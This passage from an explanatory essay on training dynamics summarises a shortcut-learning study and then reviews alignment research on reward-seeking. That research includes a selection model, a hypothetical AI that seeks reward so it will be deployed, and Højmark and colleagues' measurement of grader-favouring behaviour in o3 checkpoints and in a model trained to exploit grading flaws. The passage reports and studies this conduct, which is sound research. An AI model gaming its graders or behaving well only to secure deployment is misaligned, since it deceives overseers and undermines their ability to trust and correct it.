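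The proof for full batches also requires that the shortcut's subnetwork not be too far ahead. In one simulation, Li and colleagues start from 0.02 for the intended cue and 0.4 for the shortcut. With γ at 0.2, those values put the threshold at 46%, so full-batch training would favour the intended cue. Both theorems also describe what happens after unlimited time, as the rate of random switching approaches zero. In a real training run, hundreds of examples would almost never switch at once, so where a network starts may matter more than which state is stable.

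Li and colleagues tested the model on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and the colour agreed with the label in 90% of the images. Before training, they measured how much of the variation between images each cue accounted for. Colour accounted for 25.4% and the two groups of digits for 16.6%, so they expected the network to learn colour first, and it did. This measure of how easy a cue is to learn is not circular, because it doesn't depend on what the network went on to learn.

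They then compared full-batch training with batches of 128. Both networks fitted the training data perfectly. The examples' gradients still grouped by colour after full-batch training, but by digit after small-batch training. Reliance on colour also fell as the batches got smaller. The small-batch network scored 98.06% on ordinary test images and the full-batch one 97.10%, but accuracy on such images cannot show which cue a network uses. Small batches also allow many more updates in each pass through the data, which may explain part of the difference.

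The assumption of separate subnetworks received some support. When Li and colleagues retrained the last layer to use as few units as possible, it used three of its 32 inputs to identify the digit and a different one to identify the colour. These results come from a small network, one artificial dataset and two cues. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model ignores specific components of a network and covers only learning from labelled examples.

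### Predictions about reward-seeking

Alignment researchers have tried to make selection reasoning more precise for reinforcement learning as well. Their behavioural selection model treats an AI's decisions as the product of many patterns of computation. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Which patterns prevail also depends on the network's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others, and the model treats this separately from selection.

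Very different motivations can do equally well under selection. One AI might want reward for its own sake. Another might want something in the distant future and seek reward so that its developers will deploy it. A third might have a collection of habits that happen to earn full reward on every training task. Training would favour all three equally, just as it would favour a classifier that recognises cows and one that recognises grass equally if every cow in the training images stood on grass. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of a family of simple motivations that training would favour equally. To choose between motivations, the model's proponents consider simplicity, speed and the number of ways to have each one, but these criteria sometimes conflict.

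The motivations do imply different behaviour outside training. Suppose developers credibly offer a high reward for behaviour they say they dislike and will later train away. An AI that wants only reward should accept, while one that wants to be deployed should refuse.

*Physics of RL* hypothesises, more specifically, that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, an AI can approach each task either by reasoning about what earns reward or by using a task-specific skill. Practice on one task partly transfers to others. If reasoning about reward gives an initial advantage and transfers at least as well as the task-specific skills, adding tasks favours such reasoning. The rarer it is at first, the more varied training must be for it to prevail.

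The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption about transfer. A commenter noted that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so the argument applies to any general skill. *Physics of RL* proposes experiments to measure the advantage and the transfer, but reports none. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and reports tests of it on several training set-ups and models.

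The best evidence so far that training can produce reward-seeking comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). They cite the pneumonia detector as a precedent because in both cases a model gives the right outputs for the wrong reason. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader preferred one style of programming and the users or developers preferred the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.

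The measure is how often the first copy uses a style minus how often the second does. If the first uses it 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. Both copies read about both styles, so the subtraction controls for the possibility that a model might adopt a style merely from reading about it often. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow over the run, while gaps between other authorities stayed small. The later version's honesty also depended much more on whether the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty or one that rewarded finishing the task.

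Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. On one programming style, that model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less for a second model, which had learned to exploit such flaws less thoroughly.

Alignment writers had warned since at least 2022 that reinforcement learning might produce reward-seekers, which counts as an advance prediction of the direction of the o3 result. But that result comes from a single run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

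Olmo's training may have been shorter or less varied than o3's. That would be consistent with the hypothesis in *Physics of RL*, but using the hypothesis to explain the difference now would be fitting it to a known result. A proper test would keep the total amount of training the same, change only the variety of tasks, and compare the result with a prediction, made beforehand, of how much the gap should grow.
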